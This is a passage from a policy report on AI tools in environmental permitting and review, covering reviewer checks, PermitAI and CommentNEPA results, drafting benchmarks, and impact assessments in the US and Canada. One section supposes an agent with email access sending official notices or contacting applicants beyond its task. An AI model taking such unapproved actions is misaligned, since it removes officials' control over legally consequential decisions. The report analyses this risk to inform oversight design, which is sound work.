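**Blind double review of a sample** is the sampling check described earlier, with a third official to resolve disagreements. It is the most direct way to estimate *e* and *f* in real work, but it estimates *c* less precisely because a good model makes few errors. A sample of 200 cases at a 10% error rate contains about 20 wrong outputs. If reviewers corrected ten of them, the true correction rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

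**Seeded test cases.** The agency mixes cases with known answers into the normal workload, including some with deliberately wrong outputs. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the agency can estimate that *c* is between about 46% and 72%, without waiting for the model to make 50 real mistakes. Planting correct outputs too would reveal reviewers who score well just by overriding a lot. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the agency should copy them from past mistakes where it can. It also has to remove the test cases before they lead to a site inspection or a letter to a company.

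Asking reviewers for written reasons both when they agree with the model and when they override it removes the pressure to agree that comes from asking only about overrides. The Canadian consultation draft would require a record of overrides but not of agreement. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that participants in a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The study didn't test written reasons, and a box that staff can fill with "agree with score" would probably achieve little. A better form would require one fact from the file that supports the decision and isn't in the model's output.

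Reviewers need protected time to read the evidence they are checking. One contributor to Notice & Comment criticised a plan by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to give a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated deregulation proposal. The contributor argued that an agency working that way has abdicated its duty to deliberate and explain. This legal argument doesn't show how many errors reviewers miss in 12 minutes, but an agency can work out the minimum review time for its own files by timing careful reviewers.

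If an agency doesn't have time to review every case carefully, reviewing some carefully may leave fewer errors than skimming them all. Suppose it has 100 hours to review 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. It could spend six minutes on each. If reviewers then corrected 20% of the errors and made 2% of the correct outputs wrong, 98 errors would remain. Or it could spend 20 minutes on each of 300 outputs chosen at random. If reviewers corrected 80% of the errors in those 300 and made 1% of the correct ones wrong, about 79 errors would remain among the 1,000.

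The agency could do better still by reviewing the 300 cases where the model is least certain. If those cases contained 60 of the 100 errors, about 54 errors would remain after careful review. The agency should use some of the 300 reviews for a random sample of the other cases, because otherwise it would miss the errors the model makes with high confidence.

However, partial review changes who decides. If the other 700 outputs take effect without review, the system moves in those cases from decision support to decision-triggering, or to delegated authority if its output is the decision itself. Canada's rule on final decisions prohibits this at levels III and IV, so a department there would need more reviewers or fewer cases. The problem is smaller for an inspection list, because an official can decide which sites to visit without examining every low score.

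## What changes when the system writes text?

When a system produces only a score, an official still has to write the reasons for the decision, but a language model can write those too. Suppose a model rates a proposed quarry at 22 out of 100 for risk to groundwater. The permit officer must still explain in the file why that risk is acceptable. An analysis drafted by a language model might instead state that pumping would lower the water table by less than half a metre, so effects on nearby wells would be minor. That sentence contains a fact, an inference and a conclusion, and the agency adopts all three as its own when the officer signs the document.

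This matters because the law often requires reasons as well as a result. In a talk included in *Legal and Ethics of Tech*, a set of slides from the National Association of Environmental Professionals, the legal scholar Tuoya Saren points out that US courts assume an environmental analysis reflects human experts' judgment. Saren proposes that courts ask whether an AI-assisted analysis is genuinely the agency's own. An agency can show this more easily if its officer used a model's score but wrote the explanation than if the officer took both from the model.

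Errors are also harder to find in text. Suppose a section makes 60 factual statements, and each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that they are all right is 0.99^60, or about 55%. At 99.9% accuracy it rises to 94%, but a report with 5,000 such statements would still contain about five errors. The override rate is less useful here, because reviewers rarely accept or reject a draft as a whole. They may rewrite thirty phrases and miss the one wrong figure. But unlike a bare score, a draft with good citations lets reviewers check each claim against its source.

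Much of the work on drafting tools concerns US environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as permits for mines or power lines, before they decide. An agency can apply a categorical exclusion to a type of action that normally has no significant effect, write a short environmental assessment if the effect is not significant or is unknown, or prepare a full environmental impact statement if a significant effect is foreseeable. The act governs only the procedure, so an agency may still approve a harmful project after properly studying the effects and the alternatives.

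The level of review therefore depends largely on the word "significant". If a generated assessment calls an effect insignificant and the official agrees, the project avoids a full impact statement.

### PermitAI and its document collection

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), part of the US Department of Energy, is building PermitAI, a set of AI tools for these reviews. The tools draw on NEPATEC, a machine-readable collection of past reviews. The first version had about 28,000 documents. The newest, PNNL's *NEPATEC3.0*, has 188,330 files from 81,347 projects.

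The search tool finds past documents and answers questions about them, citing sources that staff can check. A drafting tool combines environmental reports, websites and federal data into a first draft, which an expert verifies and edits. Another tool checks citations of laws and regulations against the official texts. Federal employees are still testing these tools. PNNL's *PermitAI*, a 2026 slide presentation, reports more than 700 testers for the search tool.

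A fourth tool, PermitCE, may influence more decisions than the drafting tool. It recommends categorical exclusions that could fit a project, compares them with similar past determinations, and checks for circumstances that would rule them out. An official still makes the determination. According to Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers*, an analysis of NEPATEC 2.0, 91% of energy-related federal actions had a categorical exclusion, so most didn't need a long document. Comparing a project with past cases should make agencies more consistent, but it could also lead them to keep applying an exclusion too generously. NEPATEC 2.0 also has gaps for some key agencies, so a search that finds no similar project doesn't prove that none exists.

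### How the comment system works

Agencies ask the public to comment on projects under review. Experts traditionally read each letter, mark the substantive passages, and sort them into categories such as "terrestrial ecology" so that the agency can respond to similar points together. Raab, Nally and colleagues (2025), in *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines*, describe a PermitAI tool called CommentNEPA that divides this work into four language-model steps:

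1. Summarise each letter, leaving out its tone and who wrote it.
2. List the letter's concerns, with quotations to support each one. Ordinary software then checks that the quotations appear in the letter.
3. Assign each concern to one or more categories, following the experts' written guidance.
4. Summarise each category, with citations to the original letters.

At every step the model also rates its own output and tries again, and the best-rated version goes on to the next step. The software records all inputs, prompts, outputs and ratings, and which outputs were used to produce others, so an expert who doubts a line in a category summary can trace it back to the letter it came from. Experts can also rate outputs after each batch (for example, 100 letters), and their ratings change the prompts for the next batch.

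That last part is the optimisation. A language model writes several candidate prompts for each step, and each prompt *i* has an average loss *L*ᵢ, which is lower when people or the model's own critiques rate its outputs highly. The software picks a prompt at random with probability

P(*i*) = exp(−β*L*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−β*L*ⱼ)

where a higher β favours the best prompts more strongly. One of the options is always to write a new prompt, whose loss the software assumes to be the average of the others. If three prompts have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and β is 5, the software uses the best one about 67% of the time, the second 15% and the worst 3%, and tries a new one the other 15%.

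Experts don't have time to rate thousands of outputs, so the system also trains the critique prompts that a model uses to rate them. The loss for a critique prompt is the squared difference between the model's rating and the expert's on outputs that both have rated. The model then uses the prompts that best predict the experts' ratings to rate the outputs that no expert sees. This saves labour, but if the model misses a kind of error that the experts never happened to rate, the optimisation could favour output-writing prompts that produce that error.

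### What it found and what it missed

Raab and colleagues compared the system's choices with those experts had made earlier in four reviews. In the table, recall is the share of the experts' choices that the system also made, and precision is the share of the system's choices that the experts had also made.

| Review | Letters | Sentence recall | Sentence precision | Category recall | Category precision |
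|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fuel factory licence | 49 | 47% | 91% | 57% | 54% |
| Nuclear power plant licence | 82 | 30% | 58% | 42% | 37% |
| Migratory bird permits | 287 | 18% | 81% | 49% | 50% |
| Western solar plan | 1,198 | 24% | 73% | 51% | 36% |
| All four | 1,616 | 23% | 74% | 50% | 38% |

The 23% sentence recall probably makes the system look worse than it is, because some experts mark long stretches of text, while the system picks only the quotations that best support each concern. But recall also fell as letters got longer, and models may overlook material in long documents. Raab and colleagues leave open whether the system misses critical information. Long letters often come from lawyers, scientists and local governments, and these are the letters an agency most needs to read correctly.

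The category results are harder to dismiss. For every four categories that experts assigned to a letter, the system found about two and added about three others. Some of those additions may be reasonable, because the system could put a sentence in several categories while the experts could use only one. The study doesn't measure how often experts agree with each other, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is the model's error. Raab and colleagues conclude that the outputs are comparable to experts' work, with potentially greater precision. The table gives that conclusion only limited support, because it measures precision as agreement with the experts.

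In one of their examples, a letter about the solar plan asked the government to choose Alternative 5 "with no provision for variances", meaning no exceptions. The system quoted the sentence but described the concern only as support for Alternative 5. An official who read only the description would miss the request for no exceptions.

These results are a baseline because the system ran without expert feedback. Prompt selection improved results in a toy task, counting words with "rare" letters without being told which letters were rare, but the study doesn't show that experts' ratings improve comment processing. The current version also lets staff move comments between categories and regenerate summaries.

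### Why the developers limited it to text analysis

Raab and colleagues contrast two ways to use a language model. In one, ordinary code controls the process and calls the model for a narrow task, such as listing the concerns in a letter. In the other, the model works as an agent and chooses its own next step. They strongly prefer the first where mistakes could have serious consequences, because an agent may make changes that ordinary code doesn't manage and people can't easily review. They also warn that misreading or ignoring comments could lead to lawsuits, lost trust and less public participation. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn rules that agencies made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

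This limit is sensible and makes the system much easier to audit, but it doesn't make the analysis neutral. As with the EPA comment tools described earlier, a concern that the software misses may never get a response.

### Clear drafts with wrong facts

Drafting an impact statement is a harder test. *DraftNEPABench* (Acharya, Lakha and colleagues) tested AI systems on 102 tasks based on sections of published statements, which averaged 1,266 words and six references. Three AI models then graded the drafts from 1 to 5. The best agent, Claude Code, averaged 4.54 for clarity and 3.47 for accuracy. When GPT-5 was given relevant passages instead of working through the files itself, it scored 4.11 for clarity but only 1.90 for accuracy.

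A reviewer therefore can't judge a draft's accuracy by how well it reads. When people write badly about a subject they don't understand, the bad writing alerts the reviewer to possible errors, but these drafts gave much less warning.

Human experts also graded drafts for 25 of the tasks, giving the three agents average scores of 3.19, 3.43 and 4.10. They saw only the draft that the AI graders had ranked best out of five for each agent, so a single draft would probably score lower. The experts found recurring problems with specific facts, citations and the placement of data. The models date from 2025, and companies have since released stronger ones, so current tools should make fewer of these errors. Even so, OpenAI (2026), which helped design the benchmark, says models may not flag outdated or inconsistent source material unless told to.

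### How much time do these tools save?

The published figures are mostly estimates. The 19 experts who worked on the benchmark thought that agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time. OpenAI expects the average approval time for federally reviewed infrastructure to fall "from months to weeks". The 15% estimate isn't enough by itself to support that forecast. If drafting took one year of a two-year review, a saving that size would shorten the review by less than two months.

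PNNL's slides give an average time saving of 94% for CommentNEPA, across more than ten uses, and about 50% for research with the search tool. These are the developers' own figures, and the slides include no error rates or description of how the savings were measured. The 94% covers only the work before staff start writing responses, and rereading letters to find missed concerns would reduce the saving.

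Nuclear licensing shows how hard it is to separate the effect of AI from other changes. In June 2026, Basia Sall, chief data officer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), said that AI was shortening the agency's reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Reviews have become shorter. An NRC table shows that TerraPower's construction permit took 18 months instead of the planned 27, and the permit for Hermes 2, a test reactor project, took ten instead of 14.

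The NRC issued the Hermes 2 permit in November 2024, but an agency timeline dates its first internal AI tool to 2025. A May 2025 executive order also required the NRC to set fixed deadlines of no more than 12 or 18 months, and the NRC's *Efficiency in Motion* (2026) credits savings to audits, meetings before applications, and matching the depth of a review to the risk. AI may well have helped with recent reviews, but their durations alone can't show by how much. To measure its effect, the agency would need to compare similar applications reviewed with and without the tools, and count the errors in each group.

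Applicants also use AI. According to NEI Magazine, a tool called Gordian turned a reactor safety analysis into a 208-page licensing document in one day, which usually takes a team four to six weeks. That time was measured, but it covers only producing the text. The Department of Energy acknowledged in ANS's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* that the tool needed to get better at distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. A reactor might normally run at 700°C and have a limit of 850°C. A document that swapped the two would still read smoothly, and both numbers would appear in the source.

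### Invented citations and missing comments

According to slides from a 2026 NAEP presentation, agencies already receive AI-generated environmental reports with fabricated citations and incorrect references to regulations. This warning is plausible, but the slides don't identify a report that anyone could check.

The best-documented failures are in other areas of government. Fortune (2025) reported that Deloitte, a consulting firm, admitted using AI on a welfare report for the Australian government after a researcher found references to nonexistent papers and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In April 2026, South Africa withdrew a draft AI policy after 17 days because it cited fake research. The responsible minister said the most plausible explanation was unverified AI-generated citations, Rest of World reported. A US judge found that a federal teen-pregnancy policy relied on nonexistent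 citations, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). Invented citations don't prove that someone used AI, so the US case is weaker evidence about AI than the Australian one.

Invented citations are probably over-represented among known failures because anyone can search for a study and discover that it doesn't exist. It takes more work to notice that a real study doesn't support the sentence that cites it, and a missing comment leaves nothing in the draft to check. PermitAI's automatic checks can likewise confirm that a quotation is in a letter or that a regulation exists, but neither would find a concern that the system left out.

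### When an agent can send the letter

The tools described so far mostly produce text for staff to use. An AI agent with access to an agency's email and case-management system could also act on what it writes. PNNL already offers software that lets AI agents query more than 20 sources of data on subjects such as wetlands and protected species, but only for screening and research. The NRC planned to pilot AI agents in 2026 and to use AI in acceptance reviews, which check whether an application is complete enough to start a full review.

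The same agent could then belong to all four tiers, depending on the task:

| Task | Access it needs | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Map the wetlands in a region as general background | Read public data | Informational |
| Draft the wetlands section of an impact statement | Read the project file and save drafts | Decision support |
| Judge an application complete and notify the applicant | Send official letters | Decision-triggering |
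| Grant a categorical exclusion | Enter determinations in the official record | Delegated authority |

The third task can have legal consequences, even if it looks like routine correspondence. An agency generally has two years to finish an impact statement, and the applicant can go to court if the agency misses the deadline. For some projects that need a right-of-way across federal land, the two years can start when the agency tells the applicant that the application is complete. An agent that sent this notice too early could use up months of that time while staff waited for missing studies.

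When an agent sends a letter, the agency has to look at who made the judgment in it to determine the tier. If an officer has already found the application complete, an agent that fills in the address and sends the notice is doing clerical work. The kind of message also matters. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, separates a "lightweight exchange" from a formal request for information. An agency might let an agent send informal questions by itself but require an officer to approve every formal request.

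Permissions matter because an instruction is easier to break than a technical limit. An agent told never to contact applicants can still do so if its account can send email. Acharya and colleagues gave their agents unrestricted access so they could finish drafts without human help. That was reasonable in a benchmark, but an agency that did the same with its live systems would be relying on the agent to stay within its task. It would be safer to give the drafting agent an account that can only read files and save drafts, and to classify the agent by the most consequential action its account allows.

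An agency should therefore list and classify each task separately, even when one product performs them all, and review the classification whenever the agent gets new access. Human approval also has to come when individual cases are decided. Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting* describes an Interior Department order that would expand AI use in decisions while keeping a "human in the loop". But if an official approves a plan to "process this week's applications" and the agent then sends 40 notices, nobody has decided the individual cases, so the agent would be decision-triggering for those notices.

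## What must an agency assess before and during use?

A US federal agency must complete an impact assessment, a documented review of the system's purpose, data, effects and safeguards, before it deploys high-impact AI. Canadian federal departments must complete one for every system their directive covers. Ali and Tintawi proposed a third kind, the environmental algorithmic impact assessment, in *Governing Environmental Decisions in the Age of AI*. It has no legal force, and their revision of 30 March 2026 no longer proposes it as a separate instrument.

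### Three assessments, item by item

The US Office of Management and Budget lists seven items that an assessment must cover. Canada uses an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page. Ali and Tintawi's version must cover six items.

| Subject | US assessment | Canada's questionnaire | Ali and Tintawi's proposal |
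|---|---|---|---|
| Role in the decision | Intended purpose | Full or partial automation, and what the system does | Role, from informational use to delegated authority |
| Benefits and costs | Expected benefit compared with existing processes; costs and savings | Reasons for automating; non-automated alternatives | Not among the six |
| Data | Quality, preparation and fitness for the purpose | Source, representativeness, bias and security | Origin and limitations |
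| Effects on people | Privacy, civil rights and civil liberties | Rights, equality, health, economic interests and others | Distribution of effects |
| Effects of the decision on nature | No separate item | One question about ecosystems | Environmental stakes |
| The system's own footprint | No separate item | One question about ecosystems | Energy, emissions, water and infrastructure |
| Safeguards | Planned measures against harm | Consultation, data quality, fairness and privacy | Reasons, appeals and human review |
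| Independent check | Reviewer inside the agency | Peer review, as a separate duty from level II | Not among the six |
| Result | An official's signature accepting the risk | A score and an impact level | Conditions for changing, suspending or withdrawing the system |

For an environmental agency, the main weakness of the US assessment is that none of its seven items deals with the environment. An agency could list cleaner rivers as an expected benefit. But if a model helps decide whether to drain a wetland, the agency could complete all seven items without estimating the effect on the wetland. The drainage project might still need an environmental review, but that review wouldn't necessarily examine the model.

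The US assessment is stronger on benefits, because the agency has to compare the AI with its existing process. For an inspection ranking, the agency needs to know how many violations inspectors find without the model. None of the three instruments requires an estimate of how closely staff will follow the output.

### How Canada's questionnaire produces a level

The risk questions cover six areas, and the answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. Answers about consultation and safeguards produce a separate mitigation score of at most 75. A department that gets at least 80% of the mitigation points, which is 60, can deduct 15% from its raw score:

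current score = raw score, if the mitigation score is below 60

current score = 0.85 × raw score, if the mitigation score is 60 or more

The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Each level carries duties under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The table gives examples from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text of the directive.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Staff training | Approval to operate |
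|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | None | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Documentation | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | Documentation and courses | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

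Levels III and IV also require a human to make the final decision. After the June 2025 amendments, the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level. Other duties apply at every level, including testing, monitoring outcomes, and getting legal advice before development.

Peer reviewers can come from universities, other public bodies, non-governmental organisations or contractors. A department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* is partly for departments "commissioning a peer review", so the department whose system is under review may also be the reviewer's client.

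### A dredging permit worked through

Suppose a Canadian department builds a model to assess applications to dump dredged harbour sediment at sea. The model combines chemical tests, sensor readings and seabed images into a contamination score, and an officer decides whether to grant the permit. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions but not the points for each answer, so the points below are assumptions.

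| Area | The department's answers | Assumed points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Intense public scrutiny; complaints about the existing process; no new legal authority needed | 12 | 22 |
| System | Recognises images and assesses risk; an outside company built it; little or no ecosystem impact from running it | 10 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Hard to explain; doesn't keep learning during use | 9 | 15 |
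| Decision | Issuing permits | 4 | 8 |
| Impact | Partial automation involving judgment; effects last years and are difficult to reverse; high impact on an ecosystem; moderate impact on economic interests | 33 | 52 |
| Data | Several sources, connected sensors and images; outside companies collected some of the data | 24 | 55 |
| Total | | 92 | 169 |

The raw score is 92 out of 169, or 54%, which puts the system at level III. If the mitigation score is 58, the department gets no deduction. The department needs its deputy head's approval and training courses for staff, and an officer must make the final decision.

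If the department consults more widely and earns two more mitigation points, the current score becomes 0.85 × 92 = 78.2, or 46%. The system then drops to level II, where none of those three duties applies. It makes sense to reward safeguards, but this rule does so by letting the department drop other safeguards. The same thing can happen to any system with a raw score between about 85 and 99.

The weighting creates a bigger problem for environmental decisions, because severe harm alone can't produce a level III score. The data area is worth more points than the impact area, partly because it covers personal information and security classifications. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and 8 for the type of decision, but none elsewhere, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%. That is level II, even though the directive describes level IV decisions as having very high impacts that are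 often irreversible. Real systems would score somewhat higher because they would get some points in other areas.

Uncertainty can lower the score too. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This rule is lenient for questions about risks, though it is cautious for questions about safeguards. If a department doesn't know how long contaminated sediment would damage the seabed, it would choose the option that assumes the least harm.

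The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* warns that errors in such scores, or misreadings of them, can add risk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* reports that, after an earlier review, the secretariat listed the scoring as a subject for future reviews. A department can itself reduce the problem by treating the score as a minimum. In the dredging example, it could leave the final decision to the officer even at level II.

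### From testing to signature in the United States

The US process starts with testing and produces no score. Testing can be difficult if an agency buys a model and the vendor won't share the code or training data. In that case, the Office of Management and Budget requires other methods, such as querying the system and observing its outputs, or giving the vendor evaluation data and getting the results back. It also recommends that agencies check that vendors haven't trained their systems on the test data. An agency buying an inspection model could send the vendor last year's site records without the inspection results, then calculate the hit rate itself.

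After the agency completes the assessment, someone inside the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment for concerns and gaps. The reviewer's comments go into the assessment and to the official who will accept the risk. The memorandum doesn't give the reviewer a veto, so the official can sign despite an objection. The objection stays on file, and investigators can see what the official knew if the system later fails.

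Agencies must let trained officials accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level", and the Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to choose the person accountable for the programme's outcome. That official probably understands the work better than a central technology office does, but may also be under pressure to deliver the programme, while most of the risk falls on others. For example, if an enforcement manager accepts the risk that a ranking misses small polluters, the people living next to those polluters bear the consequences.

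Monitoring continues after deployment. Where feasible, agencies must test the system and have people review its use periodically. The monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its data and the context in which staff use it.

### Three exits from the US requirements

**Pilots.** Small, short pilots that the chief AI officer certifies are also exempt from the assessment. The agency must track each certification centrally, but the memorandum doesn't cap the number of months or cases. It also calls for letting people opt in or out when possible, which makes little sense for enforcement because the factories most likely to be flagged would have the most reason to opt out. Canada has no such exemption for pilots that affect real clients, and a department that can't meet a requirement must explain why to a government-wide review board.

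A waiver is narrower, because it lifts one or more requirements for a specific system. The chief AI officer must find that meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would be an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations. For example, an agency might waive part of the assessment for a flood-warning model if completing it first would leave a town without warnings during flood season. The "impediment" ground is easier to interpret broadly, since an agency short of staff could say that almost any extra work impedes its operations. The chief AI officer can't delegate the decision and must report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days.

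An agency can avoid all the minimum practices at once by finding that a use isn't high-impact, which also takes less paperwork than a waiver. However, the memorandum calls for agencies to report these findings to the Office of Management and Budget every year and 30 days after significant modifications, which at least gives someone a reason to look at them again.

### When must an agency assess a system again?

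The US memorandum calls for reassessment after a "significant modification", which can be a change in a system's context, scope or purpose even if the model stays the same. A change counts only if it alters the system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Each assessment must include a schedule for periodic reassessment and the requirements for reassessing after a significant modification.

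Canadian departments must review, approve and update their assessments on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. According to the Government of Canada's guide to the directive's scope, changes that call for a new assessment include better analytical capabilities, a different population of clients, and use for another service. Departments don't need a new assessment for routine maintenance, security patches, or retraining that doesn't significantly affect how the system works.

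Ali and Tintawi's proposal would require renewal on a schedule that depends on how critical the decision is, and after material changes to the model, the data sources or the "deployment scale". The table applies the three sets of rules to a factory-ranking model that never changes, assuming each instrument covered it from the start.

| What changes | US rules | Canada's rules | Ali and Tintawi's proposal |
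|---|---|---|---|
| The agency goes from ranking 200 factories in one region to 5,000 nationwide | Probably reassess, because the scope has changed | Reassess, because the client population has changed | Reassess, because the scale has changed |
| The agency ranks the same factories every week instead of every year | Reassess only if the impact changes meaningfully | Unclear; high volume is a reason for more frequent reviews | Reassess if the increase is material |
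| Officials start using the ranking for permits too | Reassess, because the purpose has changed | Reassess, because the service has changed | Not a listed trigger |
| Inspectors stop questioning the ranking | Reassess if earlier documents have become misleading | Probably wait for the next scheduled review | Not a listed trigger |

Ali and Tintawi's proposal is the most reliable when the only change is that a tool handles more cases, because it lists scale as a trigger. Canada's rules work well when the tool reaches new clients or services. The US definition is the broadest, but it depends on someone noticing that the tool's impact has changed.

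Inspectors' growing deference to the ranking is the hardest change to catch, because nobody has to approve it. A US agency could add its own triggers to the reassessment schedule. For example, it could reassess when the number of ranked sites doubles, or when the share of inspections that match the ranking rises by ten percentage points.

### Should the assessment include energy, water and emissions?

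Ali and Tintawi argue that an AI system can improve environmental monitoring while increasing environmental damage elsewhere. Their March proposal would therefore have agencies disclose the energy used to train a system, the energy it is expected to use in operation, its emissions, its water demand where relevant, and its dependence on data centres and other infrastructure. They suggest using international standards for lifecycle assessment so that agencies can compare systems on the same assumptions.

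To show why this is urgent, they cite International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's total, and could use 900–950 by 2030. These figures are a reason to pay attention to data centres in general, but they show little about environmental agencies' models because they also include everything else data centres do, such as video streaming and online shopping.

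A small inspection model has a tiny carbon footprint. Suppose an agency retrains a random forest for two hours every month on a 500-watt server. Retraining uses 12 kilowatt-hours a year, which emits about 5 kilograms of carbon dioxide at 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. An inspector's 100-kilometre trip in a car that emits 200 grams per kilometre would emit about 20 kilograms.

The model's decisions can have far larger effects. If the ranking leads inspectors to miss a leak of 100 kilograms of methane an hour for one day, the leak releases 2.4 tonnes. That is equivalent to about 67 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century, or roughly 14,000 times the model's yearly emissions. A team with two days to assess such a model should spend nearly all of that time on its errors.

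The answer can be different for language models that staff use all day. If 1,000 employees each send 50 requests a day for 220 days a year, and each request uses 3 watt-hours, they use 33,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which emits about 13 tonnes of carbon dioxide at the same rate. That equals about 660 of those inspection trips. The use may still be worthwhile, and the agency could reduce the emissions by using a smaller model for simple tasks. The estimate leaves out the energy used to train the model. The agency shares that energy use with the vendor's other customers and would have trouble calculating its portion without the vendor's data.

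Existing instruments partly address the issue. In the 2025 wording of Canada's questionnaire, departments rate how much a system's development, operation and maintenance affect an ecosystem, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and explain their choice. In the US, the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies that their internal policies should, where possible, favour models that need less data and computing power, but the impact assessment doesn't require a figure for either.

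An agency could answer most of the objection by making a short estimate for every system and a full calculation only for large ones. The short estimate would take minutes for the random forest and still draw attention to the language model. The agency should report the footprint separately from the benefits, as the model in *Algorithmic Sustainability* does for computing-related effects, so that a claim about better monitoring doesn't hide the electricity use. The agency would also need to update the estimate after changes that don't affect decisions. Under Canada's guide, an agency doesn't need a new assessment when it moves a system to another hosting location, but a move to a data centre powered by coal could greatly increase the system's emissions.

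In the 30 March version, Ali and Tintawi write that their approach "does not introduce a separate framework". They now want agencies to consider energy use, emissions and infrastructure within existing decision processes, and to review systems again when they are updated, scaled up or applied in new settings. This is easier to implement than a new instrument because an agency can add a question about energy to an assessment it already has to complete. But the revision is less specific and no longer gives agencies the list of six items.

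### Do assessments change systems?

There is little evidence that impact assessments change AI systems or reduce harm. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* spent 18 months piloting assessments that involve the people a system affects, and then published a toolkit. The organisation reports that the toolkit helps uncover false assumptions in a system's design. This is plausible, because a resident may know that a map is out of date or that neighbours have stopped filing complaints. But the reported finding doesn't show how many systems changed or whether the changes reduced harm.

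It is hard to tell from a completed assessment whether it led an agency to add safeguards. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance system gives the system a score of 30 and impact level I, under an earlier version of the questionnaire. The document also describes random manual checks of claims for which the system expects no change in benefits. Like random inspections, these checks are a good safeguard against missed cases, but the department might have planned them before the assessment began.

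Canada's process could produce better evidence. Departments are supposed to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and to publish the second version as the final result. Comparing the two versions across many systems would show which safeguards departments added in between. Departments would also have to record why they made each change, because testing, legal advice or a budget cut could have prompted it rather than the assessment.

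## What must be disclosed, and how can a decision be challenged?

Someone who objects to a permit needs to be able to test the calculation behind it. The Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, made this a legal duty on 17 May 2017. The case concerned AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a project will deposit on protected nature. The ruling, Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), covered permits for six livestock farms in the province of North Brabant. A volunteer group that looks after the Peel, a bog landscape near the farms, had appealed against all six permits.

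AERIUS is a calculation model that applies fixed equations to the emissions a user enters. It doesn't use machine learning. The case still matters for AI because the group's difficulty was with the choices and data that people had put into the model, and models that learn from data also depend on people's choices and data.

### What the software settled

In 2015, 118 of the 162 Dutch sites in Natura 2000, the EU's network of protected areas, received more nitrogen than their sensitive habitats could take. A national programme known as the PAS predicted that nitrogen deposition would fall, and allowed new projects to use part of that reduction before it happened. Applicants had to calculate each project's deposition with AERIUS, and the result determined how their application was handled.

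| Calculated deposition per hectare per year | Consequence for a project with no other harmful effect on the site |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 mol (0.7 grams of nitrogen) | No permit and no notification |
| 0.05 to 1 mol (up to 14 grams) | Usually a notification only, unless little of the room reserved for small projects was left |
| More than 1 mol | A permit, which for an increase in deposition required the province to assign some of the remaining room |

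Between July 2015 and the end of 2016, applicants filed 3,103 notifications and 4,299 permit applications. When a notification was enough, the calculation determined the outcome and no official decided the individual case. For larger projects, the province made the decision but had to use the software's figure. One of the six permits allowed a farm to keep 300 dairy cows and 320 pigs, which added as much as 2.99 mol of nitrogen (about 42 grams) per hectare per year to a protected bog.

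### Why objectors couldn't test it

The software was on a public website, along with 190 factsheets explaining its results and data, and anyone could run a calculation. But objectors often couldn't find out why the government had chosen the numbers that went into it.

The predicted fall in deposition mattered most. Average deposition was expected to drop by 295 mol per hectare, from 1,830 in 2012 to 1,535 in 2020. Existing policy accounted for 245 mol of that drop, and the programme's own measures for only 50. But measured concentrations of ammonia, a main source of the nitrogen, had stopped falling in 2000 and even seemed to be rising, although calculated emissions had continued to fall. The province replied that the prediction allowed for this, but the Council of State found nothing in the documents that showed how. If the prediction was too optimistic, the government was permitting new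 deposition on the basis of reductions that wouldn't happen.

A factsheet could also give a number without its source. The programme assumed that some farms would close and gave the expected percentage for each province. The province said the percentages came partly from a research report, but the Council of State couldn't derive them from that report. The programme also assumed economic growth of 2.5% a year and described this as a safety margin, but it didn't state the expected growth, so nobody could work out how large the margin was.

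AERIUS may still have calculated correctly. RIVM, the Dutch public health and environment institute, reported that its own research found the software's method to be correct, with no unexplained differences from the systems RIVM used in other policy areas. This wasn't an outside check, because RIVM had taken over the management of AERIUS in 2015 and 2016. But the group wanted to contest the predicted trend, and if that is wrong, even a correct method gives a wrong answer.

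### The duty to publish choices, data and assumptions

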